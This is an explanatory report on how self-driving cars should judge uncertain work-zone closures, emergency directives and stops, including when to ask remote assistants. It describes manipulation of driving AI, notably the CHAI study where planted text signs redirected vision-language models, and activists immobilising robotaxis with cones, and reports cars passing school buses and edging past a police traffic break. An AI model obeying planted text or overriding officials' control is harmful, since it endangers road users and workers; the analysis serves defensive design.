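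A valid signature proves that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the closure is still in place. Suppose an agency signs a message that closes the right lane from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m., and the crew leaves at 2 a.m. The message is wrong for the next three hours, even though its signature is still valid. The signature also doesn't prove that the roadside unit is at the closure, since a unit on a trailer in a parking lot would sign its messages just as correctly.

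Messages that expire quickly reduce this problem. A unit could send a message every minute and let each one expire after two. When the crew switched the unit off, the closure would disappear from the car's records within two minutes. But a flat battery would have the same effect, so if the messages stop while the cones are still standing, the car should treat the closure's status as unknown.

Few work zones appear to use such units. Of the three state agencies and three companies that answered the ITE survey, only Caltrans reported using them (Insignares and Gonzales, 2026, *Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report*). For now, an ADS needs to work without signed messages on most roads.

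Web feeds are protected differently, by limiting who can edit them. Caltrans lets only people with authorised accounts, including contractors and maintenance teams, enter or change closures. This keeps most outsiders from inventing a closure, but an authorised contractor can still enter the wrong lane.

### California's geofencing directives

Since July 1, 2026, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders in California have been able to send an electronic geofencing directive to a driverless car company, which then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This power comes from section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces.

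The two minutes are for passing on the order, not for emptying the area. A car going 25 mph travels about 0.8 miles in that time, so it may enter the area before receiving the instruction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

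The law covers only sudden, unexpected events that require immediate action. An official could use it for a gas leak in a trench, but not for the scheduled freeway work that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

An official may use any "commonly available communication methods" and identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates, which makes the system easy for a fire captain to use. But the law sets no method for proving that the sender is an official, and two minutes is little time to find out.

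When an official asks to start using the system, the company has 30 business days to explain how. It could use that time to agree on a signing key or a callback number. It could also act on a plausible order to clear one block while it checks the sender, but require stronger proof before clearing half a city.

**When does the order end?** An earlier draft by California DMV (2026) kept driverless cars out until the agency that issued the order let them return. The final version uses a time limit that officials set at the start and can extend. California DMV made the change to match the law after commenters said the draft went beyond it.

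SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, also asked for the time limit. It pointed out that some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return to normal before all the responders leave.

If an official forgot to reopen the area, the draft would have kept cars out indefinitely (a false alarm), whereas the final rule lets cars return while a fire is still burning if an official forgets to extend the order (a missed change). The final rule is easier for a machine to follow because every order has an end time, but a car that returns at that time still has to watch for hoses and fire engines. The law also has no explicit procedure for ending an order early, so the area may remain off limits after the emergency is over.

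The California Teamsters, a union, have promised to challenge the state's new regulations in court, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. A ruling against only the regulations would leave the two-minute duty in place, because that duty comes from the Vehicle Code.

### Deceptive cones and signs

In 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped until someone removed the cones. Better detection would not have helped, because the cones were real, but no one with authority had put them there. The cars may still have been right to stop with an object on the bonnet, but the protest showed how easily a person can immobilise a driverless car.

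Signs can also mislead the vision-language models that some developers use for driving. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues placed signs with short written instructions in front of models that controlled simulated vehicles and a small real one. The signs often changed what the models did. These models process the text in a scene together with their operator's instructions, and may treat a stranger's words as a command.

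The car can't ignore all text, because it has to read signs such as DETOUR. A safer design uses one component to record what a sign says and another to decide whether to act on it. The second component would treat the text only as a claim about the road, such as "right lane closed", and check that claim against the taper, the map and the official listing. A list of approved phrases would help, but it can't be complete, since ROADWork documents 360 different texts on work-zone signs.

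Deception also weakens the Bayesian calculation. In the example, a full taper appeared on one open approach in 10,000. If pranksters built convincing tapers on another four in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5,000 to 1,000, and the probability of a real closure from 83 to 50 percent. Ratios from ordinary days are therefore unreliable once somebody has a reason to fool the cars. Pranksters will also copy whichever cue is easiest to fake, so a car should give most weight to the hardest ones, such as a listing that only authorised people can create.

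### Should restrictions need less evidence than permissions?

One proposal is that an agent should need only weak evidence to accept a new restriction but strong evidence to accept a new permission. A self-driving car would stop for almost anyone holding a STOP paddle beside a green light, but it would need strong evidence of a flagger's authority before following their signal through a red light. American practice already has a similar rule for adult school crossing guards, who may stop traffic but may not wave it through a red light.

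The reasoning depends on the harm that each error does. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed change. The agent should act on the change if its probability *p* satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that wrongly obeying a restriction does 1 unit of harm and wrongly ignoring it does 99. The car should then obey if the probability that the restriction is authorised is above 1 percent. For a permission, the harms are reversed, so the threshold is 99 percent.

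Under these thresholds, a permission supported by a taper and a listing would pass at the earlier example's original estimate of 99.6 percent. It would fail at 91 percent, the estimate after correcting for shared causes. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when it lets an agent do something normally forbidden.

The proposal works well when a change only forbids actions or only permits them, and when obeying a false restriction delays the agent by a few seconds. It has three serious problems in other cases.

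**False restrictions add up.** Stray cones gave a probability of 2 percent, above the 1 percent threshold, so a car that followed the proposal would obey them all. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. If each trip included one approach like the one in the example, the fleet would obey about 15,000 false closures a week.

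A forged directive or a wrong listing also reaches the whole fleet within minutes, and stopped cars can block an ambulance. A false alarm then does more than 1 unit of harm, so the threshold should rise. A low threshold also makes attacks easier, because an attacker needs only a cone to stop a car.

**Many changes forbid one thing and permit another.** Suppose a crew closes one side of a two-lane road and uses cones to lead traffic across a solid centre line. A car that follows the proposal accepts the closure at 83 percent but does not cross the line, because that permission needs 99 percent. It stops in front of the cones and blocks everyone behind it.

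The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, for example, defines an "alternate route" as a temporary route that the highway patrol, Caltrans or local authorities can set up in an emergency. It may take certain large trucks along roads they normally can't legally use. The same decision closes the usual road and permits the alternate one, so a truck that accepted only the closure would have no route to take.

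A car should therefore judge the closure and the path around it as one change. If the cones are genuine, the crew almost certainly means traffic to cross the line. The remaining danger is oncoming traffic, and more proof of the crew's authority won't remove it. The car needs to check that the opposite lane is clear and that a flagger or signal is holding back traffic at the far end.

**Restrictions become hard to end.** Ending a restriction is itself a permission, because it lets the car use the lane again. If weak evidence can close a lane but only strong evidence can reopen it, false closures will accumulate in the fleet's map. The problem is worse at road works, where the END ROAD WORK sign is optional. A fleet could solve much of this by giving each restriction an expiry time based on the evidence for it, such as a few minutes for a stray cone and the scheduled end for a listed closure.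 After that, the next car should approach as if the lane might still be closed, and check.

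## Choose whether to continue, slow, stop or reroute

A car that estimates a 2 percent or 83 percent chance of a closure still has to decide how to drive. The right response depends on how likely the closure is and how much harm each response would do if it is wrong.

| Response | If a closure is in force | If there is no closure |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The car enters the work zone at full speed | No cost |
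| Slow down | Less harm, and more time to find the open path | A few lost seconds, and a slow car in front of faster traffic |
| Stop before the cones | The car stays out but may block the open lane | A blocked lane and a risk of a rear-end collision |
| Reroute | The car never reaches the zone | A few lost minutes |

If the next lane is open and has a gap, merging is usually better than stopping, because the crew wants traffic to merge.

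### The threshold for acting

The threshold used earlier for restrictions and permissions comes from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a closure is in force, C_act the cost of acting needlessly and C_miss the cost of a missed change. Assume for now that acting averts the whole loss. A car that acts then pays only if there is no closure, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_act. A car that continues pays only if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

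(1 − p) × C_act < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_act / (C_act + C_miss)

Each response has its own penalty, so each has its own threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a needless slowdown, 5 for a needless detour, 20 for a needless stop, and 200 for driving into a closure.

| Response | Threshold | Stray cones (2%) | Full taper with an arrow board (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1/201, or 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
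| Reroute | 5/205, or 2.4% | No | Yes, if an exit remains |
| Stop or stay out of the lane | 20/220, or 9% | No | Yes |

A detour is a good response to evidence that arrives early. With the numbers from the earlier example, an official listing alone raises the probability of a closure from 0.1 to 4.8 percent, which justifies a detour but not a stop. A car that checks the listing before it sets off can still choose another road.

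Assuming that acting averts the whole loss is reasonable for a car that stays out of the zone, but not for one that only slows down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that, on April 20, 2026, detected floodwater it might not be able to cross on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it had a final fix, kept them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

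If slowing prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, its threshold becomes C_act / (C_act + *e* × C_miss). When *e* is one half, the threshold doubles to 1 percent, which is still below the 2 percent for stray cones. Slowing for stray cones is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least about a quarter of the loss.

The same fraction, *e*, affects when a car should stop rather than slow down. When *e* is one half, a car that slows for a real closure still does 100 units of harm, so stopping is best above 16 percent. Between 9 and 16 percent, slowing is best, followed by stopping and then continuing.

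These harm values are invented, and the thresholds change with them. If a needless slowdown on a crowded freeway counted as 10 units of harm, the threshold for slowing would be almost 5 percent, and stray cones would no longer justify slowing.

### What slowing buys

A car that brakes at a constant rate stops in a distance of v²/2a, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 3 metres per second squared, well below the 5 that counts as hard braking in California's reports, it stops in 141 metres from 65 mph and 67 metres from 45 mph. Each second of reaction time adds 29 metres at 65 mph and 20 metres at 45 mph.

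TxDOT's Texas sign manual assumes that drivers can read a typical warning sign with words from 180 feet (55 metres) and a symbol sign from 250 feet (76 metres). A driver going 65 mph therefore can't stop between reading a sign and passing it. If the only warning were a ROAD CLOSED sign on the barricade, readable from 55 metres, even a driver who reacted instantly could stop in time only if going about 40 mph or slower.

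Advance signs solve this problem by standing well before the closure. The nearest one on a freeway should be at least 1,000 feet ahead of the taper, so a car that reads it from 180 feet has 1,180 feet left. The car covers that distance in 12.4 seconds at 65 mph and 17.9 seconds at 45 mph. TxDOT allows drivers 14 to 14.5 seconds to adjust their speed and change lanes in heavy traffic, so a car that missed the earlier signs would have enough time at 45 mph but not at 65 mph.

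Slowing also gives the car more time to collect evidence before it must commit to a stop. Suppose a car going 65 mph first suspects a closure some distance ahead and wants to remain able to stop at 3 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it can put off the decision for this long:

| Distance at first suspicion | If it stays at 65 mph | If it brakes to 45 mph at once |
|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | 0.3 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
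| 300 metres | 5.5 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

FHWA rules require an arrow board to flash 25 to 40 times a minute, so one flash cycle takes up to 2.4 seconds. A portable message sign that alternates between two messages may take 8 seconds to show both. Only the car that brakes has time to watch a full flash cycle from 150 metres, or can be sure of reading both messages from 300 metres.

If an autonomous car makes the wrong decision, it does less harm at a lower speed. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) cites survival rates of about 20 percent for a worker or pedestrian struck at 40 mph and 90 percent at 20 mph.

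They also built a system that could trigger such a slowdown, using one camera and a small computer in the car. A detector looks for signs, cones, work vehicles and workers. When its confidence is fairly high, a second model checks whether the whole image resembles an active construction site. On 490 video sequences from ROADWork, the system detected 96.5 percent of the work zones, and 68.7 percent of its detections were correct. It raised 2.6 false alarms an hour, 84.6 percent fewer than the detector alone.

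How a car should respond to such an alert depends on how often it meets real work zones. If it meets one every ten hours, only about 1 in 27 alerts is correct. At the illustrative costs, an alert this unreliable justifies slowing but not stopping.

The system was less successful at reading temporary speed limits. In 35 minutes of driving, it found 54 percent of them but never reported a wrong number. A car that slowed only after reading a lower limit would have missed almost half of them, so it should slow down when it detects a possible work zone.

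### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition may still be in danger. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The main danger of stopping on a live freeway is being hit from behind. Suppose a driver going 65 mph notices a stopped car 150 metres ahead, takes 2.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, the rate TxDOT uses for stopping distances. The driver would hit the stopped car at about 40 mph. To avoid the collision, the driver would have to brake at about 5.5 metres per second squared.

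Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the places where a privately owned automated car might stop. They conclude that stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, which is a strong reason to move the car to the shoulder or back into traffic. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on urban and rural roads because the difference in speed is smaller, but the car should still move aside if it can do so safely. They based this ranking on reasoning about scenarios, not crash data.

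Road works complicate this advice because crews often close the shoulder too. A car that waits until it is among the cones to decide whether to stop may already have passed the safest place to do so. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where a fallback stop would leave them at unacceptable risk. An operator could apply this to long work zones without a shoulder, even if its cars can normally drive through them.

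A car already inside a closed lane endangers the workers if it continues at speed, but if it stops just past the taper, it may be in the buffer space, where another stray vehicle could hit it. It should slow to a crawl at once, keep away from people and machinery, and leave through a gap only if the open lane is clear. If it can't leave, it should stop where the crew can see it and trucks can get past.

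Stopped cars can also block emergency services. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected incidents from news reports, public hearings and court records:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the North Beach neighbourhood of San Francisco and blocked its narrow streets.
- In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
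- In 2026, a car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene.

The collection shows that fallback stops can do serious harm, but not how often, because nobody reports the stops that caused no trouble. Regulators have found the problem common enough to act on. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders by blocking ambulances and firefighters or driving into emergency scenes. According to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026), the state will penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Even a far shorter delay can matter to a patient, so designers shouldn't assume that delays below that threshold are harmless.

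Pulling over isn't always right either. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. It should have stayed where it was, but its software had not recognised that she was underneath.

### Rank the constraints

Sometimes every path available to a self-driving car breaks at least one rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes ranking the rules by priority, and *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to compare two paths under such a ranking. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, identifies the most important rule that each path breaks and prefers the path whose rule ranks lower. If the two rules rank equally, it prefers the path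 with the smaller violation. If the violations are also equal, it compares the paths on less important rules.

Suppose a car is driving beside a closed lane when another car merges in front of it, with a truck close behind. The designers have ranked four rules:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay out of closed lanes.
3. Leave room for merging traffic.
4. Keep moving.

Braking hard would cause a collision with the truck and break rule 1. Driving between the cones would break rule 2. Staying in the lane would leave the merging car less room than it should have, but would break only rule 3, so the planner stays in the lane. If the designers had swapped rules 2 and 3, the planner would drive between the cones, even if it recognized the closure perfectly. Waymo listed wrong priorities of this kind as one possible cause of the problem behind its first freeway recall.

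NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a clearer example. Waymo's cars correctly stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. They also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. Some cars waiting for a bus classified themselves as impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

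The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the cars as being in the way, which exposed a ranking error that had seldom mattered before. Waymo fixed the error by ranking the duty to wait for the bus above the duty to get out of the way. Developers therefore need to recheck a ranking when other parts of the software change, because those changes can bring two rules into conflict for the first time.

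Strict ranking also works badly with probabilities. If avoiding collisions always comes first, an agent will enter a closed lane to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a collision in the open one. Designers can ignore violations whose probability is below some limit, but to choose that limit they again have to compare how bad the violations would be.

The best path can also be hard to compute. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that a hierarchy of N rules could require 2^N separate optimisations, or 1,024 for ten rules. Its planner instead gives each path a single score that rewards obeying the more important rules. In one example, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the ranking puts avoiding a collision above staying off the shoulder.

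Other planners assign weights to their goals, so a large gain on a minor goal can outweigh a small loss on a major one. Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026), in *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, give safety a weight of 0.5, smooth traffic 0.3 and progress 0.2. Their planner accounts for how the driver behind will react to a lane change, plans six seconds ahead, and revises the plan every two seconds.

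In a simulation of the M50 motorway in Dublin with one of four lanes closed for a kilometre, the planner reduced near-collisions by 35 percent compared with standard models. The planner aims for smooth traffic, so it penalises sudden braking and treats abrupt caution as a burden on other drivers. The simulated cars were already given the location of the closed lane, so the result doesn't show how well the planner would handle uncertainty.

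### The case against excessive caution

Slowing or stopping whenever the car is uncertain protects it from blame for entering a closure, but it burdens other people. In the earlier example, a fleet making half a million trips a week would detect stray cones at about 15,000 open approaches and about 300 real closures.

| Response to stray cones | Weekly cost of false alarms | Greatest possible weekly saving |
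|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 15,000 units | 60,000 units |
| Stop | 300,000 units | 60,000 units |

Stopping would lose five times as much as it saved. Slowing would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least a quarter of the harm, so even a mild response needs evidence that it works.

The best argument for caution is that a dead worker matters more than any number of delayed passengers. A designer who accepts this can raise the penalty for a missed change from 200 to 2,000 units, which lowers the threshold for stopping from 9 to 1 percent. But a needless stop can also kill someone, by causing a rear-end collision or blocking an ambulance. If the 20-unit penalty for a needless stop is too low to reflect that risk, the threshold should rise again.

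Cautious driving also doesn't guarantee that a car will brake when it needs to. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) classed an automated vehicle's behaviour as conservative or ultra-conservative in 63 percent of 210 collision-free test runs, normal in 26 percent and aggressive in 10 percent. In one group of tests that ended in collisions, the vehicle did not brake at all, although braking within the assumed limits would have prevented them. Lowering the threshold for slowing would not help there if the software never detected the danger.

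Designers can require strong evidence before a system responds drastically, as in emergency braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort brake that waits for several consecutive sensor scans before it acts on a crossing object. In simulated crossings, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76 percent, and in 1.1 percent of the cases that needed no braking. Missing about a quarter of avoidable collisions would be unacceptable in a car's only brake but makes more sense in a backup, because the main driving system should already have dealt with objects that stay visible for several scans. The same approach suits work zones, where a vehicle can slow gently on weak evidence and stop fully only on strong evidence.

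### Return to the normal rules

A car leaving a work zone has to decide when the temporary rules end. It should have strong evidence before speeding up, because it may meet a second crew at full speed if it does so too early, whereas waiting too long delays it by a few seconds.

The END ROAD WORK sign is optional, so the car may have only the cones to show where the work zone ends. A gap in them is weak evidence by itself, because one project can contain several work spaces, some miles apart. A lane may also reopen before the reduced speed limit ends, so the car should track each rule separately.

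Suppose the chance of more road work ahead is 50 percent after the last cone, and every 100 metres without a cone, sign or worker halves the odds. After 800 metres the odds are 1 to 256, or 0.4 percent, which is below the 0.5 percent threshold for slowing. Driving those 800 metres at 45 mph takes about 12 seconds longer than at 65 mph. A clear END ROAD WORK sign would let the car speed up sooner.

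A car that uses one threshold for both entering and leaving the cautious state can brake and accelerate repeatedly as its estimate fluctuates. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues prevent this with two thresholds. Their system enters the work-zone state when its confidence score rises above 0.70, and starts to leave only when the score falls below 0.45. Designers can't compare these scores directly with the cost thresholds because the scores are not probabilities.

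The system also smooths the score by adding 30 percent of the newest value to 70 percent of the previous average. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls below 0.45 after three images, or a fifth of a second at 15 images a second. This delay lets the system ignore a brief flicker but not a long gap between two work spaces. The system was much better at finding zones than at timing their boundaries. Even with a tolerance of 30 video frames either way, it matched only 43 percent of the true changes of state, such as entering or leaving a zone.

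After a complete stop, the car should wait until the condition that made it stop has ended. For a school bus, this means waiting until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo car in the Interstate 280 traffic break edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, even though the police had not released the traffic. The car hesitated, then returned to the stopped lane after officers closed the gap.

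European Union rules let a fully automated car leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a person, on board or elsewhere, has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter because it always requires human interaction before the car resumes. This requirement protects against a car wrongly concluding that the danger has passed, but it could leave many cars waiting for help if something like the San Francisco blackout stopped them all at once.

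## Ask a person and obey officials on the scene

A car that has stopped because it can't tell whether a rule has changed may need a person to decide. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more information or more authority, and few people have both. A remote assistant may recognise a flagger whom the software classed as a pedestrian, but has no authority to reopen a lane. A police officer at the junction has that authority but may know nothing about how the car works.

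### Who can help

| Person | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | The car's camera images, slightly delayed | Seconds, or much longer if requests pile up | Advises, while the ADS drives |
| Remote driver | The same images | At once when connected, but safely only at low speed | Steers and brakes, under the ordinary traffic rules |
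| Person in the driver's seat | The whole road, if they are looking | Several seconds if they were not paying attention | Drives, under the ordinary traffic rules |
| Official at the scene | The road and the emergency, but not what the car will do next | At once by gesture, more slowly by telephone | Can change the rules, within the official's powers |

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said a truck might need advice when, for example, it meets an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, a shuttle company, lets its assistants approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. A vehicle might need this approval when cones lead it across a solid centre line.

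According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car sends a question, a human assistant answers within seconds on average, and the automated driving system can reject the answer. Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before anyone replies.

Remote driving is rarer. Tesla lets its staff take control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

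These low limits make sense because the images arrive late. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarises the replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 29 feet at 65 mph but only about four feet at 10 mph.

The senator's office also worries about the delay in giving advice, citing Waymo's median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for assistants in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States. But the extra tenth of a second hardly matters in an exchange that lasts several seconds. A flagger can turn the paddle from SLOW to STOP while the assistant is still looking at the picture, so wherever the assistant is, the car has to check that the scene hasn't changed before it acts on the answer.

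### Ask when more than one action is plausible

An agent needs to ask for help often enough to avoid confident mistakes without wasting people's time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical rule for when to ask. In its example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the researchers add a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1, and the robot discards those with low scores. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

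A method called conformal prediction determines what counts as a low score. The designers collect N past cases in which they know the correct action. For each case *i* they calculate

κᵢ = 1 − (the model's score for the correct action)

so a high κ means that the model gave the right answer little support. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the κ values from lowest to highest. The value in position k is q̂, where

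k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case *x*, the robot keeps the set

C(x) = {every action with a score of at least 1 − q̂}

With 99 past cases and an ε of 10 percent, k is 90. If the 90th lowest κ is 0.7, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3. A car using this rule and facing a flagger might give "wait" a score of 0.55 and "go" 0.35. It would keep both actions, so it would ask for help. If "wait" scored 0.92, the car would wait without asking.

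C(x) is guaranteed to contain the correct action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its κ is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate.

That probability is an average over the sets of past cases the designers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and added a safety margin, so that the promised rate holds with 99 percent probability for the set they collected. With this margin, a target of 85 percent requires calibrating for about 89 percent.

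For tasks with several steps, the researchers score a whole sequence by its weakest step, which extends the guarantee to the complete task.

### What the robots achieved

The researchers first simulated a robot arm that followed ambiguous instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". They ran 200 trials of each method in each of three settings with a target of 85 percent, and their rule came closest to the target overall. They then tested two real robots:

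| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks in which the robot asked | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The rule produced correct plans at the guaranteed rate. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee doesn't cover physical failures such as the gripper dropping the apple.

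Asking accounted for much of the success. A simpler rule, which keeps adding the best-scoring actions until their scores reach a fixed total, required even more help to achieve the same rate of correct plans, with requests in 81 percent of the kitchen tasks. When the researchers replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87 percent but requests for help rose from 67 to 86 percent. An operator using a worse model can therefore maintain the rate of correct plans, but only with enough staff free to answer the extra requests.

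Driving also needs far lower failure rates than these experiments allowed. With N past cases, the rule can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/(N + 1) unless it keeps every action and the agent always asks. To guarantee a failure rate of one in 10,000, designers would need at least 9,999 past cases with known answers.

### Why the guarantee weakens in unfamiliar cases

The counting argument fails when the new case comes from a different source than the calibration cases. Suppose a company calibrates its cars on ordinary junctions, and a power cut then turns off hundreds of traffic lights. The κ of a dark junction is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If the model gives the correct action an unusually low score, the threshold may exclude that action.

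An average can hide this. Suppose the set lacks the correct action in 10 percent of ordinary cases and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, and 1 percent of cases are unfamiliar. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 60, or 10.5 percent, which is barely above the rate for ordinary cases.

If two wrong actions remain in the set, the robot asks a person, who can stop it, but it carries out a single remaining wrong action without asking. Unfamiliar cases can also leave too many actions in the set, which is safer for one car but can overwhelm the people who answer.

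Statisticians have developed variants for changing conditions. One gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which helps if a fleet moves from a city with few flaggers to a city with many. It can't help much with a kind of change that appears nowhere in the past cases. Another adjusts the working failure rate after each case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target − error)

Here the error is 1 if the set lacked the correct action and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the step. With a target of 10 percent and a γ of 0.05, one error lowers the working rate from 10 to 5.5 percent, so the robot keeps more actions in its set and asks more often. But the rate can only adjust after someone discovers the error, and a car that drives into an empty closed lane may never receive a signal that it made an error.

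Ren and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the model receives an accurate description of the objects around the robot and that the person answers correctly. A car that fails to detect a taper would probably give "continue" a high score and not ask. The second assumption failed on a street in Austin. A more basic problem arose during the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when people couldn't answer fast enough.

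### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

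Mijares Torres (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, that videos from that evening showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The company's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times. The California State Assembly paper with the count of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more also reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. It cites no source for these figures.

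A simple calculation shows how quickly a team can fall behind. The average number of busy assistants is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and every request takes 30 seconds:

| Each vehicle asks | Requests per hour | Assistants busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 500 | 4.2 |
| Every 30 minutes | 2,000 | 17 |
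| Every five minutes | 12,000 | 100 |

Even on a normal day the company needs more than four assistants, because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random and vary in length but average 30 seconds, then with five assistants about 60 percent of requests would have to wait. With eight, about 7 percent would.

If ten people are on duty when the lights go out and every car starts sending a request every five minutes, they can answer 1,200 requests an hour, or one per car about every 50 minutes. If the cars can't continue without an answer, each spends about 45 of those minutes waiting, so about 900 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment. This is a worst case, because Waymo's cars can often resolve their questions on their own.

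Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 2026. If each request took 30 seconds and any assistant could take any question, they could answer each vehicle about once every 21 minutes. That is probably plenty on most days, but nobody outside the company can check, because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

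Hiring enough staff for the worst day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively".

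This change is sensible because hundreds of cars were sending much the same question, and one person with a map of the outage could have answered it for all of them. But police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule too decisively could miss an officer's signal. The shared answer should therefore cover only the dark traffic light. Each car still has to check for people in the junction and request help with anyone it can't interpret.

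### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest public record of a remote assistant making a mistake is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes an event in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

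The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car, and nobody crashed.

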